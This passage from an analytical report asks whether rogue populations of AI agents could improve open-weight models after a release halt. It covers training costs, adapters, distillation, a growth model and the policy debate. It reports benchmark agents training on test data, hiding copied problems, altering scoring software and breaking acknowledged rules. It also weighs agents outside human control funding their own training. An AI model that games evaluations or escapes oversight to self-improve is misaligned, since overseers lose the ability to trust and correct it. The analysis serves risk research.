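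Chan and colleagues thought it highly speculative that merging could also pool whole fields of expertise. Athanor does not settle the question, because the models it merged were closely related and had learned mostly from the same data. When one agent trained a new line of models on different data and merged it into the main line, the logic score fell. Merging would be much more useful to a population if it also worked for copies that had learned very different skills.

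### Early agreement and expensive progress

Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning traces as their main source. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. Of the 447 datasets available, they looked at 43 and used 27. Two later attempts to start from other data scored lower, and the agents dropped them.

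The agents were good at catching badly formatted or overlong examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noticed some examples that looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

Zhou and colleagues think the lack of variety helps explain why progress slowed. In the last two days, the final model gained nothing from new data and improved only through merging and retraining on the team's own answers. Four copies of one agent tend to have the same ideas, and a population running on a single set of weights would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Its members could assign each other different approaches, but they might have to accept lower scores at first.

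As progress slowed, each additional point cost more. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which about $10,800 went to processors and the rest to the agents' use of Claude. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and 60 after $2,400. Raising it from 60 to the final 66.1 cost about $8,000 more, or roughly $1,300 per point, compared with $55 per point up to 60.

But a population would need to pay for the search only once. The steps listed for the final model took about 640 of the 3,086 GPU-hours, or $2,200 at the same price. Most of the rest went to testing models and to unsuccessful experiments. Anyone with the recipe could skip that work, and anyone with the finished weights could also skip the training.

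### From small base models to the agents' own weights

The agents in Athanor ran on Opus 5.5, a closed model near the frontier. Zhou and colleagues have not repeated the campaign with other agents, so nobody knows how well a team of open-weight models would do. PostTrainBench scores suggest it would manage much of the work, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came close to Opus 4.8. But Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and well ahead of even Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. Switching to an open-weight model would also save little money, because the agents' reasoning made up only 9% of the bill, and a less skilled agent could easily cost more overall by wasting more processor time.

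The size of the trained model is a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions. K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many parameters as the model in Athanor. An agent that trains a small model can learn by trial and error, and Athanor's team tested 174 checkpoints. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how this changes with scale. A run on a very small model can take minutes, so agents can repeat it to average out chance differences. With a 30-billion-parameter model, each result takes hours or days, and every repeat is another full training run. Agents then have to choose carefully among a few ideas, using noisier evidence.

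Finally, the agents in these experiments were aiming for a level that people had already reached. Alibaba published the instruct release in July 2025, and much of the public data that the agents used came from models stronger than the one they were training. Their result therefore depends on distillation, even though they did not query a teacher model themselves. A population trying to improve the best open-weight model after a halt would have no published recipe to follow and little public data from stronger models.

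The closest case to such an attempt is Shi and colleagues' own experiment at Amazon. Their agents trained a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family for a public logic-puzzle competition. Eight agents worked in each of four rounds over several weeks. The model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the leading human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June.

This result shows that agents can compete with skilled people on a model several times larger than those in the other tests. But the agents used the public scoreboard to guide their later rounds, so the result probably overstates their ability a little. The competition also measured only puzzles, and the model may have become worse at other things. The agents always started from training software that people had prepared and checked. The same system has since trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550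 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues claim only that the process ran to completion at those sizes, because they had no human result to compare it with.

Other 2026 projects are also moving to larger models. Zhou and colleagues describe RSI Arena, in which ten agents each train the same 30-billion-parameter base model and people judge the results. They mention agents that improved the software Z.ai uses to run its GLM models, which makes the models cheaper or faster to use but does not change their weights. There appears to be no public case of agents improving a finished release across a broad range of tasks, or of an open-weight agent improving a model of its own size.

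### Agents that mark their own work

Rank and colleagues had another AI model check each agent's code for cheating, and gave any run it caught the untrained model's score. In a later group of agents, the checker flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 science questions from the test, repeating them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. In an early version of the benchmark, an agent altered the scoring software.

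Some agents broke rules they had acknowledged earlier. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use an OpenAI account to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed runs, it did so anyway. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in its context.

Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The AI judge could also have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

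Not all of this rule-breaking would harm a population of agents. After failing to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of the model, which the benchmark prohibited. Agents that only wanted the best available weights would have been right to do the same.

Training on the test is different, because it leaves the agents unable to tell whether they have improved. A contaminated checkpoint gets a high score, so the agents keep it, copy it to other machines and build the next round on it. Their recorded scores would rise steadily while their real ability stayed flat or declined. In Athanor, people prevented this by keeping the scoring software out of the agents' reach and the held-out tests secret. A population would have to impose similar limits on itself, for example by having some members write and guard tests that the others never see.

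Even honest agents can be misled by their own tests. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the internal score rose to between 0.93 and 0.94 in later rounds, and accuracy on the weakest type of puzzle rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the public score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The agents recognised that the internal score was no longer a useful guide and began looking for changes that might lower it but improve the public one. They had a public score to work from only because someone else was running the competition. A population might get a similar outside check from public benchmarks or, more slowly, from its earnings.

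## Compute, money and coordination

The Athanor campaign cost about $11,800 and produced a model with 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. To improve the strongest open-weight model, agents would need much more memory and money, and probably a large group of GPUs in one place.

### Fitting the model into memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In full training, which changes every weight, a common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient (calculated from the latest examples and used to update the weight), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages based on past gradients. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed to process the training text.

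Engineers can move much of this to ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses, did so with Kimi K3. The items it lists add up to 14 bytes per parameter, but only the 2-byte weights have to stay on the GPUs.

An adapter saves more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a small correction:

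*W*′ = *W* + *γBA*

Here *γ* is a fixed number, *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, where *B* has one column and *A* has one row, *A* and *B* together contain 8,192. Only *A* and *B* need gradients and running averages, and the agents can keep *W* compressed.

| Method | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion (K3.1 Pro) |
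|---|---|---|
| Full training, everything on GPUs | 16 TB, 200 GPUs | 45 TB, 560 GPUs |
| Full training, only the weights on GPUs | 2 TB, 25 GPUs | 5.6 TB, 70 GPUs |
| Adapter over 8-bit weights | 1 TB, 13 GPUs | 2.8 TB, 35 GPUs |
| Adapter over 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB, 7 GPUs | 1.4 TB, 18 GPUs |

These are minimums for 80-gigabyte GPUs. The adapter and the text being processed take additional memory, and so does a separate copy of the model if other GPUs generate the attempts.

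Real projects have used numbers of this order. According to BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory*, Mind Lab trained an adapter for the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with RL on 64 GPUs. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that SphereLab says its software can fit such training onto one machine with eight Nvidia B200s, which have more than twice the memory per GPU assumed in the table. If SphereLab is right, a population that could rent one such machine would have enough memory, although training on so few GPUs would be slow.

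### When an adapter is enough

Adapters work best for reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compared them with full training on mathematics problems, using models with 8 billion parameters. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same scores as full training, and they needed only about two-thirds of the computation for each pass through the model.

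The likely reason is that RL provides only about one bit of information per attempt. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits, far more than the training provided.

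Supervised fine-tuning is more demanding because the model learns from every token. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded their capacity. A typical dataset carries about 1 bit per token. If an adapter stores 2 bits per parameter, it would need 3.2 billion parameters, about 0.1% of K3.1 Pro's size, to memorise the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

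A much larger dataset would need a much larger adapter. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model on about 220 billion tokens of examples before starting RL. Memorising those tokens would take an adapter with 110 billion parameters, more than the model itself has. These estimates overstate what useful learning requires, because a student doesn't need to remember the exact wording. Even so, they suggest that a population could use adapters for practice and modest distillation, while very large-scale distillation or continued pretraining would probably require full training.

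Adapters also have to be set up well. They did worse when Thinking Machines attached them only to the attention layers, and in some tests they performed poorly with large batches of examples. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* compares at least 12 methods and reports that some variants consistently beat standard LoRA while others can fail catastrophically. It also identifies a minimum adapter capacity for RL, so the success at rank 1 may not extend to every task.

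Forgetting is a further concern if agents keep training adapters on the same weights for years. Adapters generally make a model forget less than full training does, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces the forgetting they do cause to strong new directions in the weight matrices, which full training doesn't create. Training one adapter after another would probably add more of these directions and cause more forgetting.

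There is little evidence from very large models. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, trained an adapter over Kimi K3's 4-bit weights. In 12 hours, the AIME 2024 score rose from 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%). But INTELLECT-3, with less than a twentieth as many parameters, scored 90.8% in 2025, so K3's low starting score probably reflects the test conditions, such as a tight limit on answer length. The run shows that the method works on a model of this size, but it is weak evidence that K3 learned any new mathematics.

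### The price of a run

Athanor's processor bill comes to about $3.50 per GPU-hour in late 2026. The Princeton scaffold study implied a price just under $4.50 in 2025. The table applies the $3.50 price to several published runs. Some used more expensive GPUs, so their actual bills may have been higher.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 16,000 | $56,000 |
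| Alibaba's RL on an 8-billion-parameter model | 17,920 | $63,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run | 100,000 | $350,000 |
| INTELLECT-3, all training and experiments | up to 737,000 | $2.6 million |

Much smaller runs can also help a weak model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an RL experiment in which an adapter that cost about $9 to train substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. A finished release has usually had this kind of improvement already, and Khatri and colleagues found that gains follow a saturating curve, so each further gain takes more compute.

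The INTELLECT-3 figure assumes that Senghaas and colleagues kept all 512 of their GPUs busy for 60 days. They started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and trained a model that outscored Z.ai's own finished version on all six tests, by 1 to 8 points. Their model's scores were still rising when training stopped.

This is some of the best public evidence that outsiders can improve on a finished release. However, much of the supervised data was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the gain came partly from distillation. The resulting model did beat DeepSeek-R1 on four of the six tests, mainly in mathematics and programming. GLM-4.5-Air was a mid-sized model, and nobody has shown that the same budget would improve the strongest release of 2026. Prime Intellect also had 22 named contributors and a data centre.

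RL on a larger model need not cost more per step. *Miles v0.1* (2026), from the company RadixArk, describes a run on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 that used 64 Nvidia GB300s and took a median of 263 seconds per step, or 4.7 GPU-hours. A step for INTELLECT-3, a much smaller model, took about 200 GPU-hours. INTELLECT-3 used H200s, which are slower than GB300s, but each step also included 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens, at about 17 cents per attempt. The cost therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the agents need and how long they are, and hard tasks with rare successes are the most expensive.

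### Where the time goes

Most of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts. Senghaas and colleagues used 44 machines to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together.

If writing attempts and training on them take turns, the GPUs that finish early have to wait for the longest attempt. Developers avoid this by having some machines write new attempts while others train on old ones. In INTELLECT-3, the writing machines also switched to new weights partway through an attempt. Without this switching, each step took more than twice as long. But some attempts then come from outdated versions of the model and no longer show how the current one behaves, so the software discarded any that had passed through more than eight versions.

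Testing a checkpoint takes GPUs that could otherwise be generating attempts. RadixArk's engineers can pause generation to run the test, or reserve extra GPUs for testing. Agents that skip tests to save money might train a model for days while it gets worse.

Programming tasks also need ordinary computers to run the model's code safely. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once. With the standard software, a command that should have taken milliseconds could take 2.5 seconds, so the engineers built their own system. They also found that the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained the model sometimes calculated different probabilities from identical weights. Unless they corrected for this, a run could crash after several days. A population of agents would have to find such faults itself or rely on published software that already handles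 them.

### Training on scattered machines

In ordinary pretraining, all the machines must combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that means exchanging tens of gigabytes each time, which is impractical over home internet connections. Researchers have reduced this traffic up to 100-fold, but it becomes a bottleneck again as models grow.

Slow connections hinder RL less because the machines that generate attempts don't calculate gradients. They need updated weights, and they send back only finished attempts and some data for checking them. An attempt can still be useful if the weights that produced it are a few steps old.

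Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues at Prime Intellect (2025) used this approach to train the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B in *INTELLECT-2*. Volunteers around the world supplied machines to write the attempts, which took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates. Sending 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, but the slow connections caused very little delay because training continued meanwhile on attempts from earlier weights.

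The resulting model was hardly better than QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and its programming score from 66.1 to 67.8. Two other scores rose by half a point or less, while its score for following instructions fell by 1.9 points. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL before its release. It was also less stable to train than another model made from the same base model without RL. They suspect that each round of RL may make the next one harder. That would be a serious problem for agents trying to improve a model like K3.1 Pro repeatedly.

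INTELLECT-2 was also less decentralised than the volunteers' role suggests. A trusted central cluster did all the weight updates, and other trusted machines checked the volunteers' work and distributed the weights. The checks were necessary because a volunteer could use a model that needed less compute, cut answers short or pick only easy tasks. A population whose members didn't trust one another would need similar checks, and it would lose its training run if it lost the central cluster. As an ordinary company, Prime Intellect could also recruit volunteers openly, which agents outside anyone's control could not easily do.

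The distance between machines would be a bigger obstacle for the largest models. At INTELLECT-2's average transfer speed, sending K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would take more than five hours. If every machine already had the model, sending only a 3.2-billion-parameter adapter would take about a minute and a half. But each site would still need enough memory to run K3.1 Pro, which rules out ordinary home computers working alone.

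Prime Intellect returned to a single site for INTELLECT-3, with connections nearly 700 times as fast as the average in INTELLECT-2. SphereLab and Mind Lab likewise aim to use adapters to fit training onto fewer GPUs, rather than spread it over scattered machines. Adapters have made it easier to train very large models, but no one has yet publicly demonstrated agents or volunteers training one on scattered home computers.

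### What a population could pay for

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, is about AI agents that copy themselves outside human control. Such agents could grow into a large population if each extra copy earned more than it cost to run, because they could spend the surplus on renting computing for more copies. They could also spend it on training.

A training run the size of INTELLECT-3 would cost $26 per agent if 100,000 agents split it. To raise that in a month, an agent running day and night would need a surplus of about 4 cents an hour. With 1,000 agents, the cost would be $2,600 each, or about $3.60 an hour. A large population could therefore afford training that a small one could not, but only if its agents reliably earned more than they cost, which nobody has documented in any population.

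Estimates of such growth have several weak points. The first few agents may find well-paid work, but thousands of identical agents would compete for the same jobs and drive down pay. Sceptics also argue that a growing population becomes easier to detect and shut down, and that legitimate companies with many more GPUs would outcompete it.

Compute used for training can't earn money at the same time. LMSYS reports a throughput of 2,808 tokens per second per GPU for Kimi K3. If each agent used 50 tokens per second, 100,000 agents would need about 1,800 GPUs. If all GPUs are treated as equal, a training run the size of INTELLECT-3's would occupy all of them for 17 days, or take almost six months if the agents set aside a tenth of their compute for training. A scattered population would probably need many more GPUs, because the throughput figure comes from carefully tuned software.

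On the other hand, the agents have to train a model only once and can then copy it to every member. The time until the training pays for itself is

payback time = *F* / (*g* × *E*)

where *F* is the cost of training, *E* is the population's daily income, and *g* is the fraction by which training raises that income. Suppose *F* is $2.6 million, each agent earns $2.40 a day and the improvement raises income by 5%. The training then pays for itself in about 220 days with 100,000 agents, 22 days with a million, and six years with 10,000. Larger populations therefore have a much stronger reason to train.

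A release halt would also make training a safer investment. While developers keep publishing stronger weights, agents that spend six months on training may find that a better model is now available for free. After a halt, only a leak or theft could make their work obsolete in this way.

The calculation treats the population as a single buyer, but each group of agents would benefit from letting another group pay and then copying the result. A group that paid might keep its checkpoint secret to protect its advantage, in which case most of the population would gain nothing. Agents would also have to trust a checkpoint before installing it everywhere, since a faulty or sabotaged one would damage the whole population at once.

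### Whether agents would want to train a successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI may have a reason not to improve itself, because it can't be sure its successor will share its goals. An agent that wanted to protect its goals might therefore refuse to train a more capable model, much as people worry about building AI systems that don't share theirs. Many accounts of AI risk instead assume that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

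Salib argues that an agent changing its own weights runs the same risk as one creating a rival, even if it remains the same agent, because a changed version with different goals will want to keep them and won't agree to change back. He allows that an AI might be able to predict such a change and stop in time, but doubts this would work unless the AI could monitor its own goals closely.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever they want. Other critics note that some improvements, such as running faster or on more processors, pose little risk to an agent's goals, and argue that an AI with simple goals might find it easier to check that a successor shares them.

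The argument also requires agents to recognise the danger before they can train a successor. In a Lawfare podcast, Salib claims only that the danger from self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" if agents became aware of the risk first. The agents tested so far are weak evidence either way, because people instructed them to train other models and gave them no goals of their own to protect.

Even if the argument is right, it would affect some routes more than others. Better scaffolds and extra attempts leave the weights unchanged, so a cautious agent has less reason to avoid them. A small adapter trained on mathematics might seem safer than months of training on many kinds of tasks, although agents could not be certain that either would preserve their goals. A population could test a new version on a few machines while the other agents kept the old weights, but a version with different goals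 might behave well until the others adopted it.

The agents would not all have to agree to train, either. If most refused and one group went ahead, that group could copy its improved model onto more machines and outcompete the rest. Reluctance to train would limit the population's growth only if almost every group able to pay for training shared it.

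## Estimating whether a release halt caps growth or slows it

If at least some agents can train better versions and share them, the population's capability *t* years after a release halt is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *S*(*t*) + *I*(*t*)

*C*₀ is the level of the best released weights in a good scaffold on the day of the halt. *S*(*t*) is what the agents gain by themselves, through practice and better scaffolds. *I*(*t*) is what they import from the frontier on top of that, mainly through distillation. In most experiments, practice and scaffold changes bring quick gains that then shrink, so a reasonable form for the self-made part is

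*S*(*t*) = *G* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

Here *G* is the most the agents can ever gain by themselves, and *h* is the half-life, the time they take to achieve half of the remaining gain. If *h* is six months, they achieve half of *G* in the first six months and three-quarters of it by the end of the first year.

### A worked example

The following numbers are in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many points a population of agents could add to a finished release.

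Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. In this example, the rate is rounded up to 15 points a year, and the population starts 5 points behind the frontier, or four months of progress. The gain the agents can make on their own is limited to 3 points in one case, which is about ten weeks of frontier progress, and 8 points in the other, which is a little over six months.

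The table shows points relative to the population's level on the day of the halt. The last column assumes that distillation can bring the agents to the frontier's level from twelve months earlier.

| Years after the halt | Frontier | Self-made gains, limit 3 | Self-made gains, limit 8 | Limit 8, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.3 | 6 | 6 |
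| 2 | 35 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 65 | 3 | 8 | 50 |

Without distillation, the population is about 32 points behind the frontier after two years if its limit is 3 points, and 27.5 points behind if its limit is 8. It would have been 35 points behind if it had done nothing. Even with the higher limit, the population has made up only six months of frontier progress and has almost nothing left to gain.

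With distillation, the gap settles at 15 points, or one year of frontier progress, and the population's level then rises as fast as the frontier does. But distillation adds nothing for the first 13 months, so during that time a population that can distil looks the same as one that can't. The agents start only four months behind the frontier, and a method that keeps them twelve months behind can't help until the frontier has moved further ahead.

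The rise also has a limit, because a student of fixed size can absorb only so much. If that limit is 20 points above the starting level, the population reaches it after two years, and after four years it is 45 points behind. If the limit is 50 points, the population doesn't reach it for four years. Nobody knows the limit for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models small enough for a home graphics card have matched year-old frontier models, which suggests that a model with trillions of parameters has plenty of unused capacity. However, developers pretrained those small models from scratch with newer data and methods, and agents fine-tuning an old model may not be able to use its capacity as well.

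### Why the gains can't simply be added

The import term counts only what distillation adds beyond the agents' own progress. After two years, the population would reach 20 points through distillation alone, or 7.5 through its own progress alone. Adding the two would give 27.5 points and put the agents six months behind the frontier, contradicting the assumption that distillation keeps them twelve months behind.

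The gains from different routes can't simply be added, because the routes often fix the same failures. Suppose a released model fails 100 tasks, and practice alone would fix 40 of them while a teacher's solutions alone would fix 70. Adding the two gives 110, which is more than the number of failed tasks. If the fixes are independent, the two routes together would fix 82. If the teacher's solutions cover everything practice would have fixed, the total is 70. The routes also compete for the same processors.

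The example assumes complete overlap, which may be too pessimistic. The agents could learn things in their own work that no teacher knows, such as how a particular online market behaves. CNAS also points out that fine-tuning and RL can strengthen each other. A model fine-tuned on good solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in RL, so it learns from harder ones. The total after two years could therefore exceed 20 points.

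### Which assumptions decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the population with a self-made limit of 8 and no distillation. That population gains 7.5 points in two years and ends 27.5 points behind.

| Assumption | Range tried | Points gained after two years | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 4 to 10 points | 7.5 | 26.5 to 32.5 |
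| Limit on self-made gains | 3 to 15 points | 2.8 to 14.1 | 32.2 to 20.9 |
| Half-life | 3 months to 2 years | 8 to 4 | 27 to 31 |
| Frontier progress | 6 to 30 points a year | 7.5 | 9.5 to 57.5 |
| Distillation lag | 2 years to 6 months | 7.5 to 27.5 | 27.5 to 7.5 |

The speed of the frontier has the largest effect on the agents' distance from it, but it affects what they can do only if they can import some of that progress. The starting gap and the half-life matter much less than the argument over them might suggest. The distillation lag has the largest effect on the population's absolute capability, followed by the limit on self-made gains.

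The import term determines whether a release halt caps growth or only slows it. If the term is zero, the population levels off whatever the other values are. If the agents can import a tenth of the frontier's progress, for example by studying published code, they keep gaining 1.5 points a year unless they reach the student's limit. That would add 3 points over two years, which would hardly matter, but 15 over ten.

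A lag of twelve months is a guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a company post that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Those developers also pretrain new models and employ engineers, so agents with old weights and unreliable accounts would probably be slower. If the agents' lag were two years or more, distillation would add nothing in the first two years.

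### Four ways a halt could turn out

The model's results differ considerably depending on what else stops. Where the table gives two figures, they are for self-made limits of 3 and 8. The first row assumes that open releases keep trailing the frontier by 5 points and that agents simply download each one.

| Case | Points gained after two years | Points behind the frontier | What happens afterwards |
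|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 30 | 5 | The level rises and the gap stays the same |
| Only open releases stop | 20 | 15 | The level rises until the student's limit, then the gap grows |
| Access to closed models also ends | 2.8 or 7.5 | 32.2 or 27.5 | The level is nearly flat and the gap grows by 15 a year |
| Frontier development stops too | 2.8 or 7.5 | 2.2 behind or 2.5 ahead | Both are nearly flat |
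| Frontier weights leak after one year, with no access to closed models | 22.3 or 26 | 12.8 or 9 | The level flattens again and the gap grows by 15 a year |

If the halt covers only open releases and distillation works as assumed, the population gains 20 points in two years instead of 30. Its lag behind the frontier grows from four months to twelve, which gives defenders eight more months. The halt therefore slows growth, and caps it only when the student model can learn no more.

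In the growth model, a release halt caps growth if the agents also lose access to closed models. In practice, it would be hard to cut off the agents without cutting off everyone else. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and disabled both models worldwide. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

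These events show that a government can close off a model quickly, and that doing so harms legitimate customers, some of whom turned to open-weight models instead. A list of approved customers would be a serious obstacle for agents, but those customers could still publish code or text that a closed model had written, so the import term would be small rather than zero.

If frontier development stops too, the population reaches the same level as in the previous case, but defenders lose their growing lead. A population that can add 8 points to its own model passes the frontier after about eight and a half months. Defenders could prevent this by improving their closed models and scaffolds in the same ways, if the stop allowed it. Stopping frontier development gives no extra protection to a device that never gets an update, since the agents are as capable as in the previous case. Its main benefit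 is that no one creates a stronger model that could be leaked.

A leaked frontier model gives the population a new starting level. In the example, the population with a limit of 8 has gained 6 points by the end of the first year, then jumps to 20 with the leak and can begin improving the new weights. The figures hold only if the agents can afford to run the new model and gain as much from improving it as they did from the old one. Equal gains are less likely if the closed developer has already trained the model heavily.

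One leak helps this population more than all its own work, and a leak is more likely to happen during a longer halt. For illustration, if the chance of a leak were 10% a year, the chance of at least one in five years would be 41%. An open release by a developer that refuses to join the halt would have the same effect as a leak.

### What a halt on weights leaves in place

People other than the developers also improve open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed the model's refusals. This number is evidence of how many people modify released weights, but it doesn't show how much they improve them, because removing refusals doesn't add skill.

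Governments also work on open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on existing open weights and 4 combine that with training from scratch. A halt on new models might give these governments more reason to keep improving the old ones, and agents could download whatever the governments published.

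A halt is hard to define because a fine-tuned version of an old model is also a new set of weights, and it may be stronger than the original, as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 was. If the halt allows such versions, outsiders can do the population's training for it, but forbidding them means applying the halt to thousands of small groups instead of a few large developers.

Published methods may matter more. Reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI puts progress among models without such reasoning at 6 points. The reasoning models also had better pretraining, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the new training methods. But if researchers published another equally useful method, agents could apply it to weights they already had, and the limit on the gains they could make themselves would suddenly rise. Better scaffolds would also come from published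 work. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues for open weights partly because anyone can build a scaffold for them, which would remain true of models published before a halt.

Public datasets would also keep growing with outputs from closed models, new practice tasks, and text about subjects the model never learned. All of these could help the agents achieve more.

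Cheaper hardware affects how fast agents can improve the models more than how far. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $2.6 million at the time of the halt would cost $650,000 four years later. Agents on small machines would also get a one-time gain from switching to a larger model. A model that fits on a home graphics card may be a year behind the frontier, while the best open-weight model is about four months behind. Agents that became able to afford the best open-weight model would gain up to 10 points without any training, which is more than the whole self-made gain in the example.

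### The case for limiting releases

A developer that holds back its weights this year can still publish them next year, once tests have shown that they are safe or defenders have had time to prepare. If it publishes first and the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can undo the release. Each new release also gives a population a gain that its own training might never have produced, and the population only has to download the weights.

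A regulator who tests a release measures *C*₀, but anyone who downloads it also gets all the later improvements. If those improvements can add at most 8 points, a model that passes a safety test by 5 points could eventually fail it. Uncertainty about that limit is a reason to leave a margin.

Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that an American ban can reach the services most people depend on, whether platforms such as Hugging Face for the weights or companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for machines to run them. This is its response to opponents of limits, who often say that criminals will get the weights anyway. Laws against other harmful things also work without perfect compliance. For agents, the argument supports acting before publication more strongly than acting after it, since a population that already has the files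 needs no platform to copy them.

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving both sides the same model favours the attacker.

### The case against

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, is the best-known statement of the other side. CBS News counts more than 70 companies behind it, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

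The letter concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair weaknesses. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can't examine those models for faults. Open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and they keep customers from depending on one supplier.

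The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the argument about defence. CBS News reports that when the company tried to investigate, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Under a halt, a defender in that position would be limited to the same ageing weights as the agents.

Brookings argues that bans on Chinese open-weight models would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The letter similarly warns that early restrictions could push innovation overseas. If that happened, whoever imposed a halt would lose control of the releases they meant to stop.

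Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei responded that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the letter about access, competition and control for customers, but not with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He adds that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

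He wants three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar middle position, in which a model's degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's large backers have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. OpenAI had nonetheless signed the letter. A company can lobby for some restrictions and still oppose a ban, but the lobbying makes Anthropic's position look less impartial. The Next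 Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, which, if true, would mean Moonshot directly harmed Anthropic.

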